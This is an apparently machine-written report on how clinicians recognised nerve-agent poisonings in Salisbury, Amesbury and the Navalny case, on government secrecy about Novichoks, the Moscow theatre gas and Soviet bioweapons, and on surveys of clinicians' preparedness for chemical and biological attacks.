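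### Salisbury, March 2018

On the afternoon of 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in the centre of Salisbury, a small city in southern England. Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer convicted of treason in Russia, had come to Britain in a 2010 prisoner exchange. The passers-by who stopped to help did not know his background. They included an off-duty intensive care consultant and the chief nursing officer of the British Army.

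Yulia was having seizures and could barely breathe, while Sergei was vomiting and chanting incomprehensibly. Hughes found that the paramedics focused on keeping them alive and thought an opioid overdose was the most likely cause, because of signs such as pinpoint pupils. This was a sensible guess, since opioids and nerve agents both shrink the pupils and weaken breathing, and opioid overdoses were fairly common in that part of Salisbury. The hospital initially worked from the same diagnosis.

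A paramedic gave Sergei naloxone, the antidote to opioids, with no visible effect. A colleague meant to give him a second dose, but the vials had been mixed up after a bag fell over, and he injected atropine, which treats organophosphate poisoning. Hughes concluded that the accident did no harm and may have done some good.

The failure of naloxone was only weak evidence against an overdose. Suppose naloxone fails to rouse one overdose patient in five, for example because the patient has also taken other drugs, and never rouses a patient poisoned with a nerve agent. Its failure then multiplies the odds of a nerve agent relative to an opioid by five. If those odds were one to a million, they rise only to five to a million.

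Skripal's identity mattered much more. Police found his driving licence in his wallet and a Russian mobile phone on his daughter. That evening they looked up his name on the internet and learned that he might be a retired intelligence officer. Stephen Cockroft, the intensive care consultant treating the pair, had done a similar search and found the same history. Counter-terrorism police also had this information but did not pass it to the local superintendent on call, which made little difference because his officers already knew.

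Two people trained in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents also advanced the diagnosis. One was a local police officer, whom Hughes identifies only as VN005. Colleagues first consulted him about fentanyl, a powerful opioid, but by Sunday evening he thought organophosphate poisoning was quite likely. He told the detective in charge that the Skripals showed seven of 12 symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning. Scientific advisers who spoke to the superintendent that night largely discounted radiation but did not strengthen the case for an organophosphate. Hughes concluded that VN005's concerns did not get the emphasis they might have, though he was not convinced that more emphasis would have led the police to take greater precautions.

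At about 2 a.m. on Monday, VN005 and two colleagues entered Skripal's house in protective clothing to look for other victims. One of the three, Detective Sergeant Nick Bailey, became seriously ill over the next two days and spent about 16 days in intensive care. A constable who had stayed outside began to feel ill about 15 minutes after the team left him. He had pain and twitching in one eye, and its pupil had shrunk to a pinpoint. An opioid overdose would normally affect both eyes, so opioids do not easily explain his case, but Hughes does not list it among the reasons the doctors reconsidered.

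The other person with CBRN training was Paul Russell, a hospital consultant in microbiology and virology. He was not treating the Skripals, but colleagues consulted him on Monday. He advised them on protective clothing and spoke to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), whose site at Porton Down is near Salisbury. The Skripals still had symptoms including low blood pressure, a very low temperature and absent reflexes. These symptoms, and what the doctors now knew about Sergei, led them to consider an organophosphate alongside opioids and other causes, and they arranged cholinesterase tests. At about 4 a.m. on Tuesday 6 March, some 36 hours after the collapse, the results strongly suggested an organophosphate or something similar.

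Dstl supported the doctors throughout and identified the exact agent, a Novichok. Novichoks are fourth-generation nerve agents from a secret Soviet programme. The US government published guidance for clinicians on them only after the Salisbury attack. Dstl has the only laboratory in Britain that the OPCW has approved for such work. At the British government's request, the OPCW sent its own team to take samples, and laboratories in other countries confirmed the result. Hughes was sure that Russia had produced the agent.

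The Skripals were lucky that Porton Down was so close, though a hospital at the other end of the country could have telephoned the same laboratory. A doctor who knew when to call may have been harder to find than a laboratory that could help.

The doctors in Salisbury also saw people who feared they had been poisoned. The inquiry heard that 87 people went to A&E, according to the local radio station Coast FM. Hughes describes physical effects in only a few people, so most of the 87 had probably not been poisoned, though their fear was reasonable.

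### Amesbury, June 2018

Less than four months later, on the morning of 30 June, Charlie Rowley called an ambulance to his flat in Amesbury, about seven miles from Salisbury. He had found his partner, Dawn Sturgess, convulsing and foaming at the mouth. The first paramedic arrived nine minutes after the call began and found that her heart had stopped. The crews gave her oxygen and adrenaline, with naloxone as a precaution, and eventually restarted her heart. The arrest had lasted about 30 minutes or more, and her brain was irreversibly damaged. She died on 8 July.

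Rowley fell ill later on 30 June. The paramedics who attended him thought he had nerve-agent poisoning, but the police officers disagreed and proceeded essentially as if he had taken opioids, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Paramedics ‘said Charlie Rowley had nerve agent poisoning but police disagreed’*. The newspaper was reporting a brief summary by Andrew O'Connor, the inquiry's lawyer, not a finding by Hughes.

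The couple had no connection with the Skripals or with anything else that might have interested Russia, so anyone trying to diagnose them lacked the clue that had mattered most in Salisbury. Rowley was a known drug user, and two people who fall ill in one flat on the same day may well have taken the same drugs. But that explanation did not fit Sturgess. Everyone who knew her told the inquiry that she avoided drugs, contrary to some press reports.

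By the time Sturgess died, tests had shown that she had been exposed to a Novichok. On 11 July investigators found the source, a small bottle in the flat. Further work in Britain found it highly likely that the agent came from the same batch as the Salisbury agent. Lawyers for her family and for Rowley were concerned that both might have been treated for nerve-agent poisoning too late, and Hughes examined whether earlier treatment could have changed the outcome for Sturgess. He made no recommendations, which her family criticised, according to Newswav's *Novichok victim’s family call for change as they criticise inquiry report*.

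### Omsk and Berlin, 2020

On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow, and the pilots made an emergency landing in Omsk. He was pale, sweating heavily, drooling and vomiting, and then lost consciousness. The review *Selected Political Criminal Poisonings in the Years 1978–2020* reports that doctors in Omsk quickly suspected a substance that blocks acetylcholinesterase. They put him on a ventilator and gave him atropine.

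In public, however, the hospital's senior doctors said that they had found no poison in his body and that a metabolic disorder was the most likely explanation.

Navalny was flown to the Charité hospital in Berlin on 22 August. Doctors there found that he had a low temperature, a slow heartbeat and abnormal reflexes, and their first tests showed that something had blocked his cholinesterase. Charité announced this on 24 August. On 2 September the German government said that a military laboratory had found a nerve agent of the Novichok group, and laboratories working for the OPCW later supported the finding.

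The Omsk doctors may have looked for the wrong substances, or they may have recognised the poisoning and said otherwise in public. If the review is right about their early suspicion, their judgement was closer to the Berlin doctors' than the hospital admitted. Their use of atropine is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because doctors also use atropine for a slow heartbeat. Political pressure on the hospital is an obvious possibility, but a list of symptoms and drugs cannot establish it.

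The Charité doctors published their case report on Navalny in *The Lancet*. Bolt and Hengstler (2022), in *Recent research on Novichok*, cite it as the clinical account of the poisoning. The report is strong evidence about his condition in Berlin. But the doctors first examined him two days after he fell ill, so they relied on other people's accounts of his first signs of illness and first treatment.

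### Comparison with the biological cases

| Episode | Mistaken or disputed early explanation | What pointed to a nerve agent | Time to the laboratory finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto | A resident's accident with chemicals | Pinpoint pupils, low cholinesterase | Six days (sarin) |
| Tokyo | An explosion, then acetonitrile | Many patients with similar signs, and the memory of Matsumoto | Three hours (sarin) |
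| Salisbury | Opioid overdose | Skripal's history, persistent symptoms, CBRN-trained staff | 36 hours (blocked cholinesterase) |
| Amesbury | Opioids, in the view of the police | The paramedics' judgement of Rowley | Within eight days (Novichok) |
| Navalny | A metabolic disorder, according to the hospital in Omsk | Sweating, drooling, loss of consciousness | Four days (blocked cholinesterase) |

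The times are not strictly comparable, because some end when a blocked enzyme was discovered and others when the agent was identified. Several also end with a public announcement, which may have come well after the test.

The poisonings were easier to notice than the biological attacks. The salad-bar outbreak in The Dalles developed over several weeks, and the patients with inhalational anthrax near Washington at first seemed to have a virus or a stomach illness. In Matsumoto and Tokyo, large numbers of people fell ill together, so it was clear without a statistical investigation that something had happened. The victims' symptoms were also more distinctive than a cough and a fever.

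But distinctive signs only help a clinician who considers the right cause. Few clinicians have ever seen nerve-agent poisoning, whereas any British paramedic has seen overdoses. In Salisbury, paramedics noticed the pinpoint pupils but at first attributed them to an overdose.

The nerve agents also acted quickly, leaving doctors less time to correct a mistake. Doctors in Florida had days to confirm anthrax, although their patient still died. Sturgess's heart had stopped before anyone with medical training reached her, and no diagnosis could have saved the four people who died instantly in Matsumoto. Better recognition could do more for patients who survive the first minutes, and for the rescuers who handle them.

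### Whether one case teaches more than a course

These episodes seem to suggest that people learn more from one earlier case than from a training course. Police in Tokyo identified sarin in three hours, whereas identifying it in Matsumoto had taken six days. Doctors who had seen the Matsumoto victims recognised the symptoms from news reports of the Tokyo attack. In Amesbury, the paramedics suspected a nerve agent in a patient with no connection to espionage, which is difficult to imagine happening before the Skripal poisonings.

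The Matsumoto and Tokyo cases differed in more than experience, though. The Tokyo attack took place in the morning rush hour and sent thousands of people to hospital, while the Matsumoto attack happened at night in a residential area. The Tokyo police also had objects from the trains to analyse and a laboratory in the same city. They might have identified sarin quickly even if nobody had used it in Japan before. And the fire department named the wrong chemical despite the earlier attack in Matsumoto.

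In December 1994, between the two attacks, Aum Shinrikyo murdered a former supporter with VX, another nerve agent, as *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks?* notes. Police established the cause only after they had moved against the group the following year. The murder came six months after Matsumoto, but it involved a single victim in another city, without hundreds of others to make the pattern obvious.

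Salisbury is good evidence that training courses help people recognise nerve-agent poisoning. According to Hughes, there was no experience of nerve agents to draw on when the Skripals arrived. VN005 and Russell had only their training, and both helped to raise the possibility of nerve-agent poisoning within about a day. It is less clear how much their training achieved by itself, because Cockroft had found out who Skripal was without it, and Skripal's history would have worried any doctor.

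The Amesbury case complicates the claim further. The police force that attended Rowley had responded to the Salisbury attack, in which three of its officers suffered physical effects, but its officers still preferred the opioid explanation. The paramedics, who also had Salisbury as a precedent, did not. The two groups may have differed because paramedics examine patients and the police knew more about Rowley's drug use.

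A course teaches the signs of nerve-agent poisoning, such as the 12 that VN005 checked. A recent case nearby makes a nerve agent more probable before anyone has examined the patient. Doctors who move to another country still know the signs, but a nerve agent may be as improbable there as it was in Salisbury before March 2018.

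## Official records: what governments kept secret and who lacked it

When the Skripals arrived at Salisbury's hospital in March 2018, Western governments had known about Novichoks for more than 20 years, but few hospital doctors had heard of them. Official papers, leaked cables and treaty bodies' publications show much of how that gap arose. Governments also withheld facts that doctors and scientists needed about the Moscow theatre siege of 2002 and the Soviet biological weapons programme.

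A doctor may lack information because a government has classified it, or because nobody who had it wrote it up. Researchers can publish unclassified findings whenever they like, but classified findings stay secret until an authorised official releases them.

### Fourth-generation agents before 2018

The first public account came from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet programme who had worked for almost three decades at a state institute in Moscow. After he lost his job there in 1992, he and another scientist described the secret work on Novichoks in a newspaper article, according to Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'* (2018). Russian prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994, and he later moved to the United States.

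At the time, governments were completing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which states must declare and inspectors check. The strictest, Schedule 1, is for chemicals with little or no use except as weapons. Novichoks were not on it. Costanzi and Koblentz write in *Updating the CWC* (2020) that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to include them. The governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and did not want to publicise a new class of nerve agent that others might then try to make.

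Novichoks were still illegal despite being left off the convention's lists, because the convention bans using any chemical to poison people. But the OPCW's inspectors identify chemicals by comparing samples with a reference library they built around those lists, so the omission affected which chemicals they were equipped to find.

In 2008 Mirzayanov published a memoir, *State Secrets*, with more technical detail than his article. The US State Department's *Australia Group* (2009) was a confidential cable, later leaked, to American delegates attending a London meeting of the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It told the delegates to avoid any substantive discussion of the memoir or of fourth-generation agents. If someone else brought up the book, the delegates were to report it, say they were unfamiliar with the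 issue and "quietly discourage" further discussion by suggesting that it was best left to experts in national capitals.

Another leaked cable covers conversations at the OPCW in The Hague in early March 2009, a month before those instructions. In the copy reproduced by Moon of Alabama (2018), a British delegate had heard of the memoir but said that Novichoks were new to her, and thought the discussion should be left to experts in her capital. An American delegate also indicated that the subject was unfamiliar. Representatives of Finland, the Netherlands and Britain on a technical group that checks the OPCW's reference data had begun to discuss the memoir on the sidelines of a meeting.

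Moon of Alabama is a partisan blog, so its copy deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the two delegates gave almost the same answers that the State Department prescribed a month later. They may have had earlier instructions, or they may really not have known. It is hard to tell whether a diplomat is only pretending not to know about a subject, so the cables are better evidence of what governments wanted to avoid discussing than of who lacked knowledge.

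The OPCW also has a Scientific Advisory Board, which advises its director-general. Alexander Kelle (2022), a former OPCW policy officer, writes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that the board considered the agents in 2011 while preparing for a review of the treaty. The board reported in October 2012 in the *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (OPCW, 2012). In March 2013 its chair, Stefan Mogl of Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, summarised the findings in remarks published under the same title (OPCW, 2013). The board knew of Mirzayanov's claims but had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of Novichoks.

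The board did see that unlisted agents could cause trouble. Mogl warned that inspectors might fail to detect them if the OPCW strictly limited its reference library to listed chemicals. The board recommended preparing for an attack after which investigators could find no listed chemical, as happened in Salisbury five years later.

Robin Black, a former head of the detection laboratory at Porton Down, similarly said that public information was sparse and came mostly from Mirzayanov, and that nobody had published independent confirmation. Intel Today's *Did a "Novichok" programme ever exist?* (2018) quotes him alongside a Russian denial. Black was describing what others had published, so his statement does not show what Porton Down had in its own files.

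### What changed after Salisbury

In May 2018 the OPCW's director-general asked the advisory board for a report on new types of nerve agent, and asked the treaty's members to send the board information. Kelle recounts that the board found plenty of published speculation, much of it contradictory, but none of the verifiable information on medical treatment, protective equipment and detection methods that people would need to respond to another attack.

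Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying to the request, though other governments may have replied in confidence. Russia sent copies of scientific papers and patents that had already been used to claim that Western states might have invented the agents. Kelle finds that these documents could not support such claims. The board finished its report in early July, days after the poisonings in Amesbury. It urged states to share what they knew so that the OPCW and its laboratories could prepare for further cases, but to do so in ways that limited the risk of helping anyone make the agents. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz noted that the report was still not public.

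Doctors had little more information than the treaty scientists. *Novichok agents* (2018), a toxicology review that appeared online the day before the Amesbury poisonings, described the class as "lesser characterized". In July 2018 the public health agency for England issued a briefing note on suspected Novichok poisonings for emergency departments. The US government followed in January 2019 with much longer guidance for hospitals, ambulance crews and firefighters. The Utah Department of Public Safety, for example, passed it on to the state's own responders in *Fourth Generation Agents*.

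The treaty took longer to change. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1. A month later Russia submitted a rival proposal, which included some of the agents Mirzayanov had described even though Russia denied ever having researched them. After a year of objections and revisions, Russia dropped a disputed part of its proposal, and the treaty's members adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The new entries took effect in June 2020, on the 7th according to Costanzi and Koblentz and on the 20th according to Kelle. They were the first change to the schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997. According to Kelle, the OPCW's lists and technical documents still do not call the chemicals Novichoks.

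States that work with the newly listed agents at declared sites must now report that work and accept inspections. The OPCW has also added measurements of some of the chemicals to its reference library, as its science advisers had recommended. Scientists outside government also began to publish more, including work on detection and decontamination. The journalist Richard Stone had predicted such an effect in an October 2019 article in *Science*, excerpted in Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*. Most of the progress came in the last three or four of the nearly thirty years after Mirzayanov's first article.

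### Classified, or only unpublished?

Stone also wrote that the US government "for years classified the Novichok agents as top secret". This is the most direct evidence of formal classification, but it is a journalist's statement about the agents, not the treatment of patients. The State Department cable was classified at a lower level, but it contained instructions for diplomats and no medical information. Neither source shows that a government classified advice for doctors.

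The American guidance suggests that somebody had clinical data before it was published. *Fourth Generation Agents* (2019), on CHEMM, the US health department's website on chemical emergencies, refers to the results of animal studies. About six months earlier, the OPCW's advisers had found no verifiable information on treatment. Some of the results were probably from before Salisbury, because the ten months between Salisbury and the guidance is not long to plan such experiments, carry them out and turn the results into national guidance, though scientists could have done all the work in that time.

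If so, a general classification of the agents could have covered medical findings too. American rules normally require a document that repeats classified information to carry the same classification. If a doctor with a security clearance had written a treatment manual based on secret experiments, the manual would have been secret too, even if no official had decided to keep such manuals from hospitals. This explanation is plausible, but none of these records confirms it.

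Declassification would not have filled every gap. According to CHEMM, both research on these agents and experience treating patients are limited. Before 2018, doctors had few known patients to learn from. One was Andrei Zheleznyakov, a Soviet chemist who survived a laboratory accident in 1987, but the West learned of his case mainly through journalists, not from a medical case report.

### The Moscow theatre siege, 2002

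Secrecy about the gas used in Moscow in October 2002 probably did most of its harm within a few hours, whereas secrecy about Novichoks lasted for decades. On 23 October, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre. Early on 26 October, Russian forces released an incapacitating gas into the building and then stormed it. About 130 hostages died, nearly all because of the gas and the poor medical care that followed.

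The commanders had not told the ambulance crews and hospital doctors what the gas was. Many of the hostages were unconscious and barely breathing. Rescuers laid some of them on their backs, a position in which an unconscious person can easily choke, and took others away on city buses. Some doctors concluded from the pinpoint pupils and weak breathing that the patients had opioid poisoning. Officials said the antidote, naloxone, had been ready, but doctors described working without instructions. Accounts differ on how much naloxone reached the patients in time.

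A first guess of opioids was wrong in Salisbury, but in Moscow it was right, and the security forces could have confirmed it immediately.

Four days after the assault, the Russian health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, said the gas was based on a fentanyl derivative but did not name the compound. Foreign doctors had meanwhile tried to identify it by examining survivors. Toxicologists in Munich examined two Germans and reported traces of halothane, an inhaled anaesthetic that is not an opioid. Anyone who relied on that result alone might have looked for the wrong treatment.

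Ten years later, Riches, Read and colleagues at Porton Down gave a fuller answer in *Analysis of Clothing and Urine from Moscow Theatre Siege Casualties* (2012). They tested clothing from two British survivors and urine from a third, and found evidence of two opioids of the fentanyl family, though they could not tell in what proportions the Russian forces had used them. Black, who had described the sparse public evidence on Novichoks, co-wrote the study. It supported Shevchenko's general description and made it more precise, but was published far too late to help patients. It also relied on samples from only three people, because Russia had not released the composition.

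The OPCW's science advisers discussed both Novichoks and incapacitating chemicals in the same review. They considered it wrong to call incapacitating chemicals "non-lethal", because any chemical is toxic at a high enough dose and nobody can predict what dose each person will receive. They recommended that the OPCW develop the ability to identify these substances in case it had to investigate their use.

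In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use gas in the siege, given the danger that the militants would blow up the building. But it found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning and carrying out the rescue badly. The court criticised the poor exchange of information between services, the late evacuation, and the lack of medical equipment and treatment at the scene. Because there were so many failures at once, it is impossible to say how many people better information alone would have saved.

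The security forces had a good reason for secrecy before the assault, since a leak could have led the militants to detonate their explosives. That reason no longer applied once troops controlled the theatre. The commanders could then have told every crew, without revealing which opioids they had used, that the patients had opioid poisoning and needed naloxone and help with breathing.

### The Soviet biological programme

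The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and became one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official texts. It then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, and many knew only a cover story about its purpose.

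Western intelligence agencies suspected a biological arsenal, partly because of the accident at Sverdlovsk, but knew little about the programme's scale or Biopreparat's role. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described what he knew. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. The two men had held different posts and broadly confirmed each other's accounts, which gave Western governments much better grounds for believing them than either account alone would have.

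Britain and the United States at first kept Pasechnik's information from the public. They raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, in 1990 and sent experts to several Soviet sites in January 1991. A public accusation might have weakened Gorbachev while he was negotiating other arms agreements. Western governments were now also keeping the Soviet secret from their own microbiologists and doctors. The main facts became public over the following years, and Alibek published a memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999.

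Secrecy also mattered outside intelligence agencies, as in the case of smallpox. The Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate the disease and donated large amounts of vaccine. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated. Countries stopped vaccinating, and medical schools had less reason to teach students how to recognise the disease. Alibek later said that the Soviet programme had continued to develop the virus as a weapon. If he was right, health officials in the 1980s decided how much vaccine to keep, and teachers decided what to drop from their courses, without knowing the main reason for caution. His account helped persuade American officials to rebuild their vaccine stocks.

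Specialists have questioned some of Alibek's claims, especially about work he did not see himself. Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders still depend heavily on what he and a few other former insiders remember.

### The case for secrecy

The main reason for secrecy is to keep dangerous knowledge from people who might use it. A large state can develop a new agent by itself, but a small group is much less likely to, and it will not look for a class of weapon it has never heard of. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist, told Stone that Western countries had wanted to keep information about Novichoks "as limited as possible" for this reason.

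Governments still had something to protect after Mirzayanov published his memoir, because readers could not tell which of the conflicting published accounts were accurate. A government that publicly confirmed or corrected the memoir would have told them. This helps explain the State Department's instructions to its delegates, since even a well-informed denial could have revealed something.

Governments also need to protect their sources. If Britain had published Pasechnik's account in detail while his former colleagues were still in the Soviet Union, the Soviet authorities might have suspected them of helping him. Potential defectors also have good reason to stay silent if they see a government expose its sources. This argument for secrecy is weaker once a source speaks publicly, as Mirzayanov did in 1992, but other sources may still be at risk.

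Koblentz also said officials feared that if they listed the Novichoks in the treaty, they would have to regulate the ingredients too, which could burden the chemical industry and give enemies clues about production.

It is hard to know how well secrecy worked. No terrorist group is known to have used a Novichok, which is consistent with secrecy having succeeded. But terrorists rarely use nerve agents of any kind, and Aum Shinrikyo, which did, used sarin and VX, about which far more was public. Terrorists might not have acquired Novichoks even if governments had discussed them openly.

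### The case against

Secrecy cannot keep knowledge of a weapon from the state that invented it. If Russia produced the Salisbury agent, as Hughes concluded, the attacker already knew what Western governments were keeping secret, while the hospital and the treaty's scientists lacked information that could have helped them prepare.

Secrecy harms doctors partly by limiting what they consider, because they cannot compare a patient's signs with an explanation they have never heard of. In Salisbury, the first treatment did not depend on naming the agent, and Porton Down was close by. Earlier openness would probably have helped more with protecting staff and prompting doctors to consider a nerve agent than with choosing the first drugs. Secrecy could do more harm at hospitals far from a specialist laboratory, in countries without one.

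Secrecy also limits teaching. Instructors without a clearance cannot include a classified agent in a course, and those with one cannot discuss it with uncleared students. Textbooks then present the published agents as if no others existed. Students cannot tell what is missing, and some later become the experts others consult, so the effect can last for years.

Secrecy also makes false claims harder to refute. After the Salisbury attack, people cited patents and papers that mentioned Novichoks to suggest that Western countries had invented them. Kelle shows that the documents did not support this. But the governments that knew most had published almost nothing, so the public had little to check the claims against.

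The people who decide what to classify also tend to see the risks of openness more clearly than its benefits. If an attacker uses a document that an official released, everyone can see who made the mistake, but if a doctor misses a poisoning because the document was kept secret, probably nobody will connect the two. Even a careful official therefore has an incentive to withhold too much.

### Can doctors have the guidance without the weapons knowledge?

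Much of this disagreement disappears if governments can give doctors what they need without telling attackers how to make anything. The American guidance of January 2019 is a good test of this because it covers the agents that the United States had reportedly treated as top secret.

CHEMM explains how to recognise nerve-agent poisoning, protect staff, decontaminate a patient's skin and hair, and give supportive care and antidotes. It warns that the poisoning can be hard to tell from an overdose of opioids or other street drugs, which is what paramedics in Salisbury first mistook it for. It tells staff to contact a poison centre and the local FBI coordinator, and says government specialists can help on request. The main treatments are those doctors already use for other nerve agents, with some changes for this class.

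Medical staff can use this guidance without knowing how to make the agents. It has to describe some of the agents' effects so that staff understand why the extra precautions matter. An attacker can read those passages too, but knowing how to protect a nurse or treat a patient is of little help in producing a weapon. On this evidence, doctors' guidance can be separated from weapons knowledge well enough to publish it.

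One weakness of the test is that the guidance did not reveal that the agents existed, whereas it would have in 1995. The United States published it ten years after Mirzayanov's memoir and after two poisonings that were reported worldwide. In 1995, officials could still have given hospitals more cautious general advice on unfamiliar nerve agents, without naming a new class or explaining why they were offering it. That would have improved treatment and staff protection, but it would not have made doctors more likely to suspect such an agent.

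A laboratory needs more information than a hospital does, because its chemists need reference data on a particular agent to identify it. Anyone who has to judge whether a text describes a real weapon faces the same difficulty, including AI evaluators without access to classified information. The OPCW's advisers asked governments to share what they knew with the OPCW in a way that limited the risk, not to publish all of it in the open literature. Governments could have shared it this way well before 2018.

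## Surveys and tests: what clinicians and scientists are taught and can recognise

Published guidance only protects patients and staff if clinicians learn it and remember it when they need it. Most researchers studying this have used questionnaires. A few have given doctors simulated cases to diagnose, and some have sent actors into hospitals. There is less research on scientists, and most of it concerns whether they have thought about misuse at all.

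### Questionnaires and interviews

*A survey of UK acute clinicians' knowledge of personal protective requirements* (Bond, Buckingham and Schumacher, 2015) tested 98 British registrars, who are doctors training to become specialists: 51 in anaesthetics, 26 in intensive care and 21 in emergency medicine. The registrars answered multiple-choice questions about the lung and skin protection a doctor would need while resuscitating a patient exposed to each of nine hazards. They did best on SARS, a viral lung disease, with 76% of answers matching national recommendations. They scored about 60% for anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox, and only 20 to 30% for chemical warfare agents such as sarin and mustard gas.

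The low chemical scores are less alarming than they look, because in 60 to 80% of the wrong answers, respondents chose too much protection. The journal version of the study, *Survey of UK Health Care First Responders' Knowledge of Personal Protective Equipment* (Schumacher, Bond and colleagues, 2015), reports that 80% of participants overrated the protection they would need against sarin. Doctors in an unnecessarily heavy suit work more slowly and clumsily, but they are unlikely to become casualties.

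Bond and colleagues found no improvement on a 2009 survey, despite national and regional training in the years between. *Personal Protection during Resuscitation of Casualties* (Brinker, Prior and Schumacher, 2012) describes that earlier survey of 75 registrars in anaesthetics and emergency medicine in the South Thames region of England. Registrars finish their training and move on, so many in the later survey would have been new to the grade. The comparison suggests that newer registrars knew about as little as their predecessors, but it does not show that trained doctors had forgotten what they learned. Bond and colleagues give no response rate, so the 98 doctors who responded may have been keener than their colleagues.

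Neither survey tested whether respondents could recognise a hazard, because the questionnaire named it each time. The ambulance crews in Tokyo and the paramedics in Salisbury, by contrast, had to choose their clothing before anyone had identified the poison.

In *Assessment of community healthcare providers ability and willingness to respond to emergencies*, Crane, McCluskey and colleagues (2010) asked health workers in Florida about recognition. They emailed 22,800 invitations, of which 13,676 came back undelivered. They received 2,279 responses, which is 25% of the 9,124 invitations that presumably arrived and 10% of all those sent. Half of the respondents were nurses, about a quarter were physicians and most of the rest were pharmacists.

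Only 22.6% of respondents counted as competent to recognise that an illness or injury might come from a biological, chemical or radiological agent. The figure was 34.5% for physicians, 18.4% for nurses and 17.3% for pharmacists. These appear to be self-ratings, not test results. Asked a more general question, 55.5% said they did not feel prepared to identify and manage a biological attack, and 3% felt very prepared.

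Some of the Florida figures are inconsistent. Crane and colleagues list starting treatment among the respondents' strengths in their summary, but in their detailed results it has the lowest rating of all the clinical skills, at 17.9%. They report an overall clinical competence of 45%, but their published percentages and weights give about 42%. The low rating for recognition appears in both the summary and the detailed results, so it is probably a sound rough measure of confidence.

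Health workers who had taken a course or taken part in a drill rated themselves higher. In Florida, those with earlier training had 2.86 times the odds of being classed as prepared. *On the front lines*, a survey of American family physicians in October 2001, had a much higher response rate (614 of 976, or 63%) and found a similar result. Physicians with bioterrorism training had 3.9 times the odds of saying they would know what to do in an attack. Training may have made these people more capable, or it may have raised their confidence without improving their diagnoses. People already interested in the subject are also more likely to sign up for a course.

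Two American surveys from 2004 show how much clinicians' confidence can vary. Of 377 clinicians who attended a short course on bioterrorism, 88.6% said they were confident of recognising the illnesses it could cause. Among 820 physicians in the Yale New Haven Health System, between 48.8% and 71.0%, depending on the disease, said they were not confident of doing so. Nobody formally assessed the course attendees' diagnostic accuracy, so it is unclear whether the course improved their ability to recognise these illnesses or only their confidence.

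Interviews can explain survey answers better than a questionnaire can. *Preparedness of Emergency Room Nurses for Bioterrorism* (Jeon and Kim, 2025) reports on three online discussions with 13 South Korean nurses from six emergency centres, held between March and June 2022. The researchers asked the first participants to suggest others, so there is no response rate, and 13 nurses are too few to represent the profession. None had received specialised training on bioterrorism in their emergency work. Some of the men remembered training for chemical attacks during their military service, including exercises in a gas chamber.

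The nurses also disagreed about how likely a biological attack was. One thought it a real possibility in a divided country at an unstable time, while another thought it very unlikely because a treaty forbids biological weapons. Faced with the same patient, they would start with quite different estimates of the chance of an attack, and a course that taught only symptoms would not change that.

### Knowledge questions and medical schools

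Nofal and colleagues gave 1,030 emergency and laboratory staff in Riyadh 12 multiple-choice questions on biological agents and the illnesses they cause. The average score was 4.92. Most questions had three to five possible answers, so someone who guessed throughout would score about three. On a separate set of 38 true-or-false questions about preparedness and policy, the average score was 22.8, compared with the 19 expected from guessing.

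The staff did well on facts that had been in the news, and 76.8% knew that inhalational anthrax is the deadliest form. They did worse on questions that would matter when diagnosing a patient. Only 40.8% knew that most of the high-risk diseases begin like influenza, and 47.2% could tell the rash of smallpox from that of chickenpox. When Nofal and colleagues asked which symptoms are uncommon in inhalational anthrax and so help distinguish it from an ordinary respiratory infection, 28.7% correctly chose a runny nose and sore throat. Another 38.1% chose signs of meningitis, which doctors had suspected in the first anthrax patient they recognised in 2001.

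Half of the participants were nurses and some were laboratory staff, who do not normally make diagnoses. The scores therefore reflect an emergency department's whole workforce, and its doctors may have scored higher.

Such surveys make up most of the literature. *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices associated with bioterrorism preparedness in healthcare workers* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a review of studies published between 2008 and early 2023, included 16, nine of them from the United States. Fifteen were quantitative, mostly surveys that questioned people once. Nine of those 15 failed at least one of the review's quality checks, which concerned whether the sample was representative and whether people who did not reply might have answered differently. The Florida survey passed every check despite its 25% response rate, so passing is weak evidence that a survey is reliable.

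Li and colleagues catalogued the subjects that researchers had asked about but did not combine the scores. A combined score would have been hard to interpret, because some researchers asked only about botulism and others about the chain of command in an emergency. Nine of the studies included questions on early identification.

Many clinicians did badly on these questions because nobody had taught them the subject. *Undergraduate teaching on biological weapons and bioterrorism at medical schools* (Green, Cladi and colleagues, 2013) surveyed all 38 medical schools in the United Kingdom and Ireland in 2012. Thirty-four replied, an unusually high response rate of 89%. Six taught students specifically about biological weapons and bioterrorism, four about chemical weapons and three about radiation used as a weapon. Four schools planned to introduce teaching on bioterrorism, and 25 had no such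 plans.

The figure of six may be too low, because eight of the eleven schools that answered a follow-up question about the topics they covered said they taught students to recognise the relevant illnesses. Some schools probably teach anthrax or botulism alongside other infections without thinking of it as teaching about weapons.

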